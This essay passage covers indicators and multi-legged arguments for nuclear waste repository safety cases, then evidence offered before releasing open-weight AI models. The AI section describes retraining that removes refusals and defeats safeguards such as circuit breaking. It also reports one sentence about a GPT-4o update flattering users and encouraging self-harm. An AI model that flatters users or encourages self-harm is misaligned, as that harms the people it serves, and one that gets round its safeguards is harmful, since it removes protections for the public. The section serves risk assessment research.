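Performance indicators can also make a useful process look useless. In some of the studies, uranium's low solubility kept most of it inside the waste packages, but its more toxic decay products dissolved and moved into the clay. The radiotoxicity outside the packages was therefore almost the same as the amount that had left the solid waste, so the solubility limit seemed to hold almost nothing back. Becker and colleagues warned that without this limit, far more radiotoxicity could pass beyond the clay and the rock.

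### The SPIN tests

The SPIN team recalculated four national assessments of repositories in granite, using seven safety indicators and 14 performance indicators. The Spanish study covered 6,640 tons of spent fuel, and the German one covered 6,250 tons, a quarter of the waste in that repository. The Swiss study covered glass made from reprocessing waste, and the Finnish study covered a single defective canister holding about two tons of fuel. The results therefore cannot show which country had the best design.

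The team used national limits for dose and, for concentration, measurements of uranium, thorium, potassium and rubidium in Finnish, Swiss and Czech groundwater. For flux, it took estimates of what groundwater naturally carries out of two kinds of granite landscape, 26 and 93 Sv a year, and rounded their average to 60.

| Indicator | Reference value | Peak values in the four studies | Preferred period |
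|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 0.1 to 0.3 mSv a year | About 0.000001 to 0.01 mSv a year | First several thousand years |
| Radiotoxicity concentration | 2 × 10⁻⁵ Sv per cubic meter | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ Sv per cubic meter | Several thousand to several tens of thousands of years |
| Radiotoxicity flux | 60 Sv a year | 0.00033 to 1.6 Sv a year | Hundreds of thousands of years and beyond |

The team judged these three indicators useful and recommended calculating all of them for every period, but giving each the most weight in its preferred period. Flux eventually replaces concentration as the preferred indicator because assumptions about dilution, like those about diet, become unreliable over time.

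The team left four safety indicators off the final list. Two added up everything released since closure, and the team thought they gave a regulator little information beyond the flux and had no reference value clearly relevant to safety. Another would have compared each radionuclide's concentration with its natural level, but the team could not find natural levels for all the radionuclides in the waste. The last compared each radionuclide's release rate with its own reference value, which works only where a regulator has set such values, as in Finland.

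The tests also showed that looking only at concentration can lead an analyst to focus on the wrong radionuclide. In the German study, iodine-129 accounted for nearly all the radiotoxicity in the water, but carbon-14 and cesium-135 contributed most of the dose at many points in time. Iodine-129 is about 190 times as harmful as carbon-14 when measured by the dose from swallowing it, but the ratio fell to less than four when the German analysts included other exposure routes, such as food.

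### Later work in Germany and the Netherlands

The German study *Safety and Performance Indicators for Repositories in Salt and Clay Formations* (Wolf, Rübel and colleagues, 2008) then applied the same three safety indicators to repositories in both rock types. Its reference values were each no more than about a third of the natural level: 0.1 mSv a year for dose; 2 × 10⁻⁶ Sv per cubic meter for concentration, based on German drinking water; and 0.1 Sv a year for the flux into an aquifer above the Gorleben salt dome.

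The reference value for flux was the hardest to settle. The researchers had measured uranium and thorium in the Gorleben groundwater, but had to estimate radium and the other decay products. Using older figures for how strongly each element sticks to sand, they calculated a natural flux of 14.8 Sv a year, which implied far more radium than German groundwater normally contains. Newer figures gave 0.27 Sv a year, and assuming no sticking gave 0.33. A reference value set at a third of the first result would have been about 5 Sv a year, some 50 times more lenient than the one they adopted.

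The researchers expected no release from the salt repository if everything went as planned, so they had to assume accidents to have anything to calculate. In one, the seals in the shaft and tunnels all failed. The concentration and flux came very close to their reference values, while the dose was about a tenth of its reference value. The dose alone would have shown a comfortable margin, but the other two indicators would have given a regulator reason to look more closely at the seals. In the other accident, two undetected pockets of brine opened into the repository, and all three indicators were almost 100,000 times below their reference values.

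For the clay repository, the three indicators rose and fell together and gave similar margins. Wolf and colleagues took this as agreement because they had derived the three reference values independently. But they explained that the curves had similar shapes because their simple model left out the rocks above the clay. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the calculated release is right.

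The Dutch program, OPERA, was planning a safety case for a repository in the Boom Clay formation. In *Development of Safety and Performance Indicators*, Rosca-Bocancea and Schröder (2016) selected indicators for the safety case by reviewing earlier work, including SPIN and PAMINA, a later European project that tested indicators in clay, salt and granite. They recommended the same three safety indicators for much the same periods, and left the reference values to another part of the program.

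They listed one more possible measure, the energy that radioactive decay releases each second in a cubic meter of groundwater. Calculating it requires no assumptions about biology, but that also makes it a poor indicator of harm, and it had no established reference value.

The Dutch list also includes a chain of performance indicators, one for each stage of a radionuclide's journey. With invented numbers, suppose that a fifth of the waste's original radiotoxicity remains when the containers fail. Half of that then leaves the waste packages, a thousandth of what leaves the packages gets out of the clay, and half of what leaves the clay reaches the surface. The share that reaches the surface is:

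0.2 × 0.5 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.00005

Here the clay provides most of the containment. A chain like this would clearly show the kind of reliance on one barrier that Nevada objected to at Yucca Mountain.

According to Rosca-Bocancea and Schröder, the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Indicators in the Safety Case* (2012) recommends including complementary indicators in every safety case. A developer who follows this advice may still have no legal limit to meet for any of these indicators.

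### Finland's limits on release rates

Finland did make one of these indicators binding. After the first several thousand years, yearly limits on the release of each long-lived radionuclide replaced the dose limit. The table lists some of the release limits in force in 2002, when the SPIN team used them, with the radiotoxicity of each amount calculated from the team's coefficients.

| Radionuclide | Limit (million becquerels a year) | Radiotoxicity of that amount |
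|---|---|---|
| Plutonium-239 | 30 | 7.5 Sv |
| Iodine-129 | 100 | 11 Sv |
| Carbon-14 | 300 | 0.17 Sv |
| Cesium-135 | 300 | 0.6 Sv |
| Technetium-99 | 3,000 | 1.9 Sv |

The developer divides each radionuclide's release by its limit and adds the fractions, and the total must be below 1. A repository that released 40 million becquerels of iodine-129 and 150 million of carbon-14 a year would score 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 and comply. If it also released 6 million becquerels of plutonium-239 a year, the total would rise to 1.1 and it would fail. EPA's release test for WIPP also adds fractions, but it counts everything that escapes over 10,000 years. The Finnish rule let developers average releases over up to 1,000 years, so a release at nine times the limit could pass if it lasted only 100 years and nothing escaped in the other 900.

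If the regulator had considered only the harm from swallowing each radionuclide, every limit would allow the same radiotoxicity. The limit for carbon-14 is much stricter than it would be on that basis. A likely reason is that the regulator based the limits partly on models of how people near the site might live in future, and carbon passes readily into food. The regulator still had to guess about the surface environment, but it did so once, when it wrote the limits, as with the conventions at Yucca Mountain.

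This division of labor is sensible, but it makes the limits specific to one site. When the SPIN team applied them to the German study, the total exceeded 1, although the calculated dose was well below the German limit. Becker and colleagues cautioned that the limits did not apply directly to other sites.

The NRC's Part 60 gives performance indicators legal force by setting minimums for individual barriers, such as the life of the waste packages and the travel time of groundwater. In its 1994 report, the IAEA warned that focusing on single barriers could distract from the safety of the whole repository, and in 2003 it noted that the Part 60 minimums had caused difficulties.

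### Natural levels as a yardstick

Most reference values for complementary indicators rest on the assumption that natural radioactivity is generally safe, but some of it isn't. Radon in buildings can give people extreme doses of hundreds of millisieverts a year. Under the regulators' assumption that risk is proportional to dose, even ordinary background radiation causes some cancers, and a repository's release would add to that risk.

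The SPIN value for concentration looks safe enough when converted into a dose. A person drinking two liters a day of water at that level would receive about 0.015 mSv a year, a tenth of the US limit for the first 10,000 years. But this check relies on a hypothetical water drinker, an assumption the indicator was supposed to make unnecessary.

Natural levels also vary enormously. In deep Finnish groundwater, the highest uranium concentration the SPIN team reported was over 900 times the median. A strict comparison with local levels would favor putting a leaky repository where the water is already radioactive. The IAEA foresaw this argument and declined to support it, calling its rationale "doubtful and controversial."

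The reference value also depends on the size of the area chosen. SPIN's 60 Sv a year is the natural flux from 200 square kilometers. A developer who chose 5 square kilometers would get a reference value of 1.5 Sv a year, which the peak flux of 1.6 Sv a year in the Spanish and German studies would slightly exceed.

The same release can look large or small depending on whether it is measured as total radioactivity or as concentration. Under Yucca Mountain's rules, 500 million becquerels of iodine-129 a year, mixed with 3.7 billion liters of water, comes to about 0.14 becquerels per liter.

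| Measure | Result | Reference value | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose from drinking water | 0.01 mSv a year | 0.15 mSv (US limit) | One-fifteenth |
| Radiotoxicity concentration | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ Sv per cubic meter | 2 × 10⁻⁵ (SPIN) | Three-quarters |
| Radiotoxicity concentration | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ Sv per cubic meter | 2 × 10⁻⁶ (German) | Over seven times too high |
| Radiotoxicity flux | 55 Sv a year | 60 (SPIN) | Nine-tenths |
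| Release of iodine-129 | 500 million becquerels a year | 100 million (Finnish) | Five times too high |

The two failures show that a developer free to choose its own reference value could make almost any result look good. Regulators can prevent this by fixing the value, or at least the method for deriving it, before they see the results. The failures do not show that such a leak would be dangerous, because the European values were not designed for Nevada.

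Another problem with flux is that nobody can measure a natural flux directly, so analysts usually multiply a measured concentration by an assumed flow of groundwater. If they use the same flow to dilute the repository's release, the flow cancels out, and the ratio of the two fluxes equals the ratio of the two concentrations. Becker and colleagues acknowledged that in such cases the flux gives no information beyond the concentration.

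All three safety indicators also start from the same calculated release. In the Finnish study, which assumed people were exposed only by drinking 500 liters of water a year, the dose was the radiotoxicity concentration multiplied by that volume. If the model had understated the iodine release tenfold, both numbers would have been ten times too low. Complementary indicators protect against mistakes about future diets, and sometimes about dilution, but not against mistakes about how radionuclides move through the barriers. In the four SPIN studies, the calculated time for iodine to cross the granite ranged from 31 to about 71,000 years.

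## Do several imperfect arguments add up to strong confidence?

Dose, concentration and flux all depend on the same calculated release, but other arguments for a repository are less closely related. A groundwater model and a study of an ancient ore deposit can both mislead, but probably for different reasons. The main reason to use several arguments is that they will rarely fail together if the causes of failure are unrelated.

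### Two arguments with a shared assumption

Suppose each of two arguments for the same safety claim has a 10 percent chance of being unsound. If their possible flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are unsound is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent.

Now suppose both arguments depend on the same estimate of how fast groundwater moves, and this estimate has a 5 percent chance of being badly wrong. Each argument may also have a flaw of its own. Let *p* be the chance that an argument is unsound, *s* the chance that the shared assumption is false, and *u* the chance of a separate flaw when the shared assumption is true. Then:

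*p* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*u*, so *u* = (0.10 − 0.05) / 0.95 ≈ 0.053

chance that both are unsound = *s* + (1 − *s*)*u*² = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

Each argument is as good as before, but the chance that both are unsound is now five times higher. Adding more arguments of the same kind hardly reduces that chance.

| Number of arguments | Chance that all are unsound, if unrelated | Chance that all are unsound, with the shared assumption |
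|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 1% | 5.3% |
| Three | 0.1% | 5.01% |

The last column cannot fall below 5 percent, however many arguments the developer adds. These figures are the chances that none of the arguments gives a good reason to think the repository won't leak. They are not the chances of a leak, because an unsound argument may still have a true conclusion.

Checking the shared assumption helps more than adding a third argument. Suppose an outside expert who would notice a bad groundwater estimate half the time examines the estimate both arguments rely on and finds nothing wrong. The chance that the estimate is wrong falls from 5 to about 2.6 percent, and the chance that both arguments are unsound falls from 5.3 to 2.8 percent.

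### What repository arguments have in common

The most obvious thing the arguments share is site data. For example, DOE's 1988 maximum for the amount of water soaking into Yucca Mountain was far below its later maximums. A dose calculation, an estimate of package life and a short calculation of travel time could all have used the 1988 figure, and all three would have understated the amount of water.

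Several arguments can also rest on the same mistaken model of the rock. Geologists may assume that water seeps through the rock's pores when most of it actually flows through a few cracks. That assumption influences where they drill and which natural sites they consider comparable. If they choose a natural site because it resembles their model, its agreement with the model is only weak evidence that the model is right.

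The same team often prepares several of the arguments, so a process it has overlooked will be missing from all of them. The developer usually pays for the work and chooses which studies to commission, which can affect the results even if everyone is honest. Scientists who expect clay to hold radionuclides well may repeat a measurement that suggests otherwise but accept one that agrees. This tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes is called confirmation bias.

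### Arguments with several legs

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have studied the same problem under the name "multi-legged arguments." The safety case for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, used two legs to support a claim about its reactor protection software. One concerned how well the developers had produced the software, and the other, analysis and testing of the finished product.

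In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) calculated how much confidence a second argument adds. They separated two sources of doubt: an argument's assumptions may be false, and its evidence may be misleading even if the assumptions are true. With a 10 percent chance of each, one argument gives 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent confidence. How much a similar second argument helps depends on how likely it is that the assumptions of both are false together.

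| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence with two legs |
|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% | 89.1% |

These figures assume, pessimistically, that two valid legs are no more convincing than one, so confidence cannot exceed 90 percent. If two valid legs made the claim certain, the last figure would be 97.2 percent. A second leg therefore adds more confidence if it differs from the first in its evidence as well as its assumptions.

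Bloomfield and Littlewood also combined a statistical argument with a purely logical one, whose conclusion must be true if its assumptions are. When the two arguments' assumptions were independent, confidence reached 98.1 percent. For a repository, the mass-balance argument about sulfide and copper canisters plays a role similar to that of the logical argument.

They doubted that the legs of a real argument are ever independent, because discovering that one assumption is false suggests that the experts understand the whole system less well than they thought. They also cited a study which found that physicists had been overconfident for more than a century about the accuracy of their measurements of constants such as the speed of light, even though many separate groups had checked one another's work.

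Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, multiply the doubts left by different arguments for the same claim. If one argument gives 95 percent confidence and another gives 90 percent, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 percent, so confidence is 99.5 percent. They then multiply that figure by their confidence that the arguments are independent. If that is 90 percent, the result is about 89.5 percent.

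That is less than the stronger argument provides alone. The method counts confidence as zero if the arguments turn out to be related, although the stronger one would still provide 95 percent. Including that 95 percent gives 0.9 × 99.5 + 0.1 × 95, or about 99 percent. The low figure is still a useful warning that the apparent gain depends on whether the arguments are independent, a judgment the developer has to defend.

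Multiplying doubts is also wrong if each argument covers only part of the claim. At Gorleben, the salt's long history showed that undisturbed salt keeps water out, while tests around an old tunnel showed that salt can recover from mining. Suppose each question accounted for half the initial doubt, and the arguments removed 95 percent of the first half and 80 percent of the second. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rule for such cases, overall confidence is the weighted average of the two figures, 87.5 percent. Multiplying the doubts would have given 99 percent. Many arguments in a repository safety case are of this type, so even a long list may cover the whole claim only once.

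### When good news lowers confidence

A second favorable result can even reduce confidence. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models an argument with two "legs" for the claim that a program would fail less than once in 1,000 uses. In one leg, engineers run the program thousands of times without a failure. In the other, they verify mathematically that it matches its written specification. Testing can mislead if the "oracle," the standard for judging each test result, misses failures, and verification can mislead if the specification is wrong.

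With one set of inputs, each argument alone left 12 percent doubt, and the two together left 4.5 percent. This is a large improvement, though multiplying the two doubts would have given 1.4 percent.

With another set, 10,006 tests without a failure gave 99.96 percent confidence. Adding a successful verification reduced this to 96.7 percent, even though verification alone would have raised confidence from 80 to 96.6 percent.

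The successful verification raised the chance that the specification was wrong from about 0.04 percent to 3.7 percent. In the model, the program had only about a 1 percent chance of being perfect, so checking it against a correct specification would almost always have revealed a fault. Littlewood and Wright assumed that checking it against a wrong specification would never reveal one. If the specification was wrong, the oracle probably was too, and the 10,006 tests then provided very little evidence.

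Littlewood and Wright did not say whether real experts would ever hold such beliefs, and some of their inputs look unrealistic. They also found no case in which adding successful tests to a successful verification lowered confidence. But the reasoning applies outside software. If a laboratory reported that 50 samples of very uneven rock all matched the developer's model perfectly, a reviewer might suspect the laboratory of adjusting its method to fit the model. The reviewer might then also trust the laboratory's earlier results less.

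### Does varied evidence confirm more strongly?

In philosophy of science, the variety-of-evidence thesis holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. Bovens and Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that the thesis has exceptions.

In one model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or gives random results. Suppose it has a 20 percent chance of being reliable and, if it is not, gives a positive result 20 percent of the time. Someone who starts with 50 percent confidence in a hypothesis and tests it directly should be 88 percent confident after two positive results from the same instrument, but only 84 percent confident after two from separate instruments. An instrument that gives random results would rarely produce two positives in a row, so the repeated result is evidence that the instrument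 is reliable.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to treating unreliable sources as random. A badly calibrated instrument usually makes the same error every time, so repeating the measurement does not reveal the problem. When Claveau modeled unreliable sources as biased, fully independent sources did better than a single shared one, as the thesis predicts, but the thesis could still fail when sources were only partly independent. A later model in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* allowed for both random error and bias, and also produced exceptions to the thesis, but over a considerably smaller range of inputs.

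Bias can still be a problem when one source reports on different things. Claveau and Grenier's *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* gives an abstract example that applies easily to a repository site. Suppose geologists think there is a 50 percent chance that a rock has held its natural uranium in place. They ask a laboratory to look for two chemical signs, each of which appears in a third of rocks that have held their uranium and in 1 percent of those that have not. The laboratory has a 75 percent chance of being reliable and about an 8 percent chance of being biased toward finding the signs.

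Confidence rises from 50 to 79 percent when the laboratory reports the first sign, then falls to 67 percent when it reports the second. The second report raises the chance of bias from 39 to 67 percent, because a laboratory with this bias would always report both signs, while both would appear only about one time in nine even in a rock that had held its uranium. If a separate, equally trustworthy laboratory had found the second sign, confidence would have risen to 93 percent.

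Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb." Their example suggests that a developer who wants varied evidence should vary the laboratory as well as the test.

### Recording support, opposition and doubt separately

Few repository arguments come with reliable probabilities. In *Geological disposal programme design and prioritization in the face of uncertainty*, Paulley, Metcalfe and Egan (2012) describe a method called evidence support logic that requires less precision. Analysts break a claim into smaller ones. For each, they score the evidence for and the evidence against separately, and treat whatever remains as uncertainty.

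For example, analysts might score the evidence on whether a clay layer is continuous at 0.6 for and 0.1 against, leaving 0.3 uncommitted. An ordinary probability of 60 percent would imply a 40 percent chance that the layer is broken, even though the analysts have little evidence of a break. If they scored the evidence at 0.7 for and 0.5 against, the total would exceed 1, which shows that the evidence conflicts.

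The analysts then combine the scores. If every smaller claim must be true, confidence in the main claim can be no higher than confidence in the weakest one. If any one is enough, they use the score of the strongest. They can also record how far each smaller claim would be sufficient by itself, and mark claims that rely on much the same evidence so that they do not count that evidence twice.

Paulley and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary British site. After desk studies, most of the scores are uncertain. Surface investigations then reduce the uncertainty, but they also produce evidence against the site, as borehole data cast doubt on whether there is enough suitable rock. A single percentage might have stayed the same even though the reasons behind it had changed. The developer can see from the separate scores that it has a new problem to solve, perhaps by changing the layout of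 the tunnels.

Analysts have used the method in Japan to judge whether areas were promising enough to investigate, and at Hanford in Washington State to assess confidence in safety strategies for waste stored in underground tanks. The method still relies on judgment, because somebody has to choose the scores and the rules for combining them. A developer could make a weak case look strong by deciding that any one of five arguments was enough, but a reviewer would see that choice written down and could challenge it.

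In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) mark each claim true, false or uncertain instead of using numbers. They allow "true" or "false" only when knowledge is strong. Among other things, somebody must have actively looked for counter-evidence, and any source with a conflict of interest must have had its evidence independently verified. If an essential claim is uncertain, the conclusion is uncertain too.

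Hafver and colleagues let an assessor assume a claim without strong knowledge if someone can enforce it, or can detect when it stops being true and respond. This may work for the crack-detection tool in their example, but not for a sealed repository, where nobody will be able to respond. A regulator using their method might have to mark long-term safety "uncertain" indefinitely. Reasonable expectation is less demanding because it allows a positive decision despite some uncertainty. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tried the method on real cases.

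### What an inaccurate assessment can justify

Whether an error matters also depends on the decision. In *Foundations of site selection procedures for deep geological repositories*, Navarro (2025), who works for Germany's nuclear waste regulator, examined what assessments can justify when a country chooses among sites.

Pessimistic assumptions can help show that a site is safe, but they are little use for showing that it is unsafe. If a pessimistic calculation gives a dose of 0.2 mSv a year against a limit of 0.15, the site may still be safe, because realistic inputs might give 0.02. To reject it as unsafe, analysts would need to choose assumptions that favor the site and still get a dose above the limit. Navarro notes that a regulator might also reject a site because nobody could demonstrate its safety with reasonable time and resources, but this is different from showing that the site is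 unsafe.

As with conventions about future people, an error that affects two sites equally does not change which is safer, even if it puts both on the wrong side of a dose limit. The comparison is less reliable when the sites are in different rocks, as they may be in Germany, because a mistake about clay would not affect a site in salt.

### Selection, conflict and vague words

Critics of converging arguments can object that a developer may publish only the favorable ones, which can be misleading. If an analogue study has a 1 in 4 chance of looking favorable even when the barrier does not work, the chance that three out of three studies look favorable by luck is only 1 in 64. But if the developer commissioned 12 studies and published only three favorable ones, the chance of getting at least three by luck is 61 percent.

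The best protection against selective reporting is a public list of studies, drawn up before anyone knows the results. Reviewers can then ask about any that are missing from the developer's case. Independent review is less effective if the reviewers see only what the developer selected, or were trained to make the same assumptions as the developer. Reviewers who collect some of their own data can find errors that others would miss.

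Developers can also record possible objections (called "defeaters" by specialists in safety arguments) and their replies to them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes ranking objections partly by how likely they are to be upheld and how much damage they would do. By these criteria, an objection to a shared assumption deserves early attention because it could undermine every argument that relies on it.

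Another objection is that nobody has said what to do when good arguments conflict. One site might have the lower calculated dose while another keeps more of the waste inside its barriers. Navarro argues that the definition of safety must then include a rule for combining the two measures, although any rule can only be approximate. The regulator should choose the rule before seeing the results, because afterward each side will prefer the one that favors its own site. Evidence support logic can show that arguments conflict, but not how much conflict is acceptable.

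Words such as "sufficient" and "adequate" can also hide disagreement. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that differing interpretations of the phrase "fair chance" contributed to the failure of the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Numbers do not always prevent such misunderstandings. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, managers relied on reassuring risk figures while engineers had serious concerns about the rubber seals in cold weather. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore check the logic of an argument and the objections to it first, and use numbers only as a supplement.

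Making decisions in stages partly answers this objection, because the developer has to say which decision its confidence is enough to support. The Nuclear Energy Agency's 1999 group also wanted each safety case to include a strategy for dealing later with any uncertainty that could compromise safety. Such a strategy is most useful when a later stage can test an assumption that many arguments share. For example, once tunnels are dug, geologists can check their walls for cracks that the boreholes missed. If the developer has already written down how many cracks it expects and which arguments depend on that number, an unexpected count will weaken all of those arguments and be harder to explain away.

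## What evidence is offered before AI model weights are released for good?

Until a repository operator seals the tunnels, it can still find a mistake and take the waste out. An AI company that publishes its model's weights for download gives up that option on the day of release, because it can't get back the copies people make. Any evidence that the model is safe enough to release therefore has to come first.

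### Why nobody can undo a release

An AI language model produces its replies by doing arithmetic with its weights, numbers that the developer sets by training the model on huge amounts of text. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly all of them weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

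With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on its own computers and customers send it requests. The company can record those requests, block dangerous ones, ban a customer or withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the old version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI could not have taken it back.

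Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot see what they ask it. They can switch off any separate program that screens requests. They can also train the model further, which may stop it from refusing dangerous requests. Websites that host models can delete the files, which stops many casual users but not anyone who has kept a copy. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

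Open release also has large benefits. Researchers can examine the model directly, people can adapt it to languages that big companies neglect, and a hospital could use it without sending patient records to anyone else. Refusing every release would lose these benefits even when the model is safe.

### Tests of dangerous capability

Developers usually begin by testing whether a model could help someone do serious harm. In biology, they might ask it to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. In computer security, they ask it to break into a practice program and retrieve hidden text.

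These tests measure only part of what someone would need to misuse a model. A model may answer exam questions about viruses well and still be little help to a beginner in a laboratory. An uplift study gives more direct evidence because it compares how well people do a task with and without the model.

A test can also measure the wrong thing. On one widely used multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, a model that always picked the longest of the four answers would score 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) discovered this in *Deep Ignorance* and dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

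Refusals cause a more serious problem for open-weight models. On a set of questions about creating biological threats, gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then retrained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, and the copy scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20 percent. The first score was accurate for the model OpenAI planned to publish, but it didn't show how well the model could do after other people retrained it.

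### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, who could retrain an existing model but not build an equally good one from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to retrain one copy for biology and another for hacking, and released neither.

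OpenAI rates a model's biological capability "High" if the model could give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3, one of its closed models, below that level, so the researchers used o3 for comparison.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Four biology tests run by OpenAI | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Generally the best, though some differences were within chance |
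| Biology tests run with SecureBio, an outside nonprofit | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Five simulated computer networks | Neither broke into any without hints | Not compared |

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the retrained copies were below "High" in both fields, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

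This is much better evidence than a test of the unmodified model, but it shows only how far OpenAI got. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they might not have reached the true maximum, because their training data were limited and their supporting software was simple. EPA warned of the same problem at Yucca Mountain, where a supposed worst case might not be the worst. Misusers can also try methods invented after OpenAI ran its tests.

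The reassuring hacking results also depended on weaknesses that developers were already working to fix. The model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up too soon. It had few difficulties specific to hacking, so a later model that was better at long tasks might hack much better without special training. The researchers also estimated that the model would solve 75 percent of the professional puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. An attacker would risk detection long before making that many attempts on a live system, but could search published code for flaws in private without that risk.

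### Removing hazardous material from the training data

A developer can also try to keep the model from learning dangerous material at all. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch on the same general text, some with documents about hazardous biology and some without. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

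They used a list of suspicious terms to find the documents. The stricter version removed every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8 percent of the main training text. In a milder version, a second program checked some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On hazardous biology, they did no better than chance when the researchers hid the answer choices and measured which answer each model gave the highest probability. The researchers then retrained the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of material the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it, and they withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added after training.

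That retraining took about 17 hours on two processors. Renting them at an assumed $4 an hour each would cost about $136, whereas OpenAI imagined a misuser with at least $1 million. The study therefore shows that filtering works much better than the alternatives against a cheap attempt, but not how well it would work against an expensive one. The models tested were also far smaller than today's leading ones.

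A filtered model answered well when the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer, so a model that can search the internet may be able to look up what its developer kept out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model might add little.

OpenAI had less success with filtering. For gpt-oss, it reused its filters for hazardous material and cut some biology data roughly in half. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced. Casper and colleagues conclude that the results may depend on how developers filter, and that this is hard to study because developers often don't say how much data they removed.

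### Moonshot's attempt with hacking

*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported in October that Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model before publishing the weights. The company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33 percent.

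The share of tasks the model failed therefore doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but it still succeeded at about four out of five. Its other training had improved its hacking far more than the removal reduced it.

The result in *Deep Ignorance* may not apply to K3.1 Pro. Maier says K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot probably removed material only from that later stage, after the model had learned a great deal about software. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the text before training began. Hacking is also harder to separate from useful skills, because someone who repairs software needs to understand how attackers break it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit such abilities.

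### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

Other researchers try to change a trained model so that dangerous abilities are hard to restore, but this has been less successful than filtering. Developers of these methods often report that a safeguard withstood retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other teams tested such safeguards, even the best lasted only several hundred retraining steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one step can use many examples. Outside tests before release are still worth asking for, since developers may not think of every way to defeat their own method.

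Some safeguards fail even when nobody is attacking them. O'Brien and colleagues tested one called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous topics. It quickly stopped working after they retrained the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles, so a company adapting a model for harmless work could remove the protection without noticing. The filtered models did not have this problem.

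But circuit breaking, unlike filtering, could keep a model from using a hazardous passage supplied to it. The two safeguards complemented each other in most of the tests, much as a metal canister and a layer of clay do in a repository. Even together, they failed against attacks that combined retraining with a supplied passage.

### Comparison with what people already have

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond that posed by existing models and other tools. If someone who wants to misuse a model can already download an equally capable one, publishing another may add little risk. OpenAI used this argument for gpt-oss, reporting that on most of its biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well.

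OpenAI had not retrained the competing open-weight models, which probably made them look weaker than a determined misuser could make them. This error would overstate the marginal risk of gpt-oss, so it does not undermine OpenAI's conclusion. The comparisons with closed models are more doubtful. The biology tests used a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained not to refuse and that the public could not use. Wallace and colleagues treated its performance as the most that someone might get out of the public o3 by tricking it. A real customer would face refusals and monitoring, so an open-weight model with similar scores could add more risk than this comparison suggests.

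The answer also depends on which model a developer chooses for comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 48 points higher than K3 on Moonshot's hacking test, but it might add almost nothing compared with a rival that scored 80 percent. Repository developers can likewise choose which natural level of radioactivity to compare with a leak.

Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose each new release is 10 percent more capable than the best model already available. No single step looks alarming, but after ten releases the best model is about 2.6 times as capable as at the start (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6). Wallace and colleagues and Bengio and colleagues both warn about this. A developer can avoid it by also setting an absolute limit, a level of danger at which it will not release a model whatever its competitors have done.

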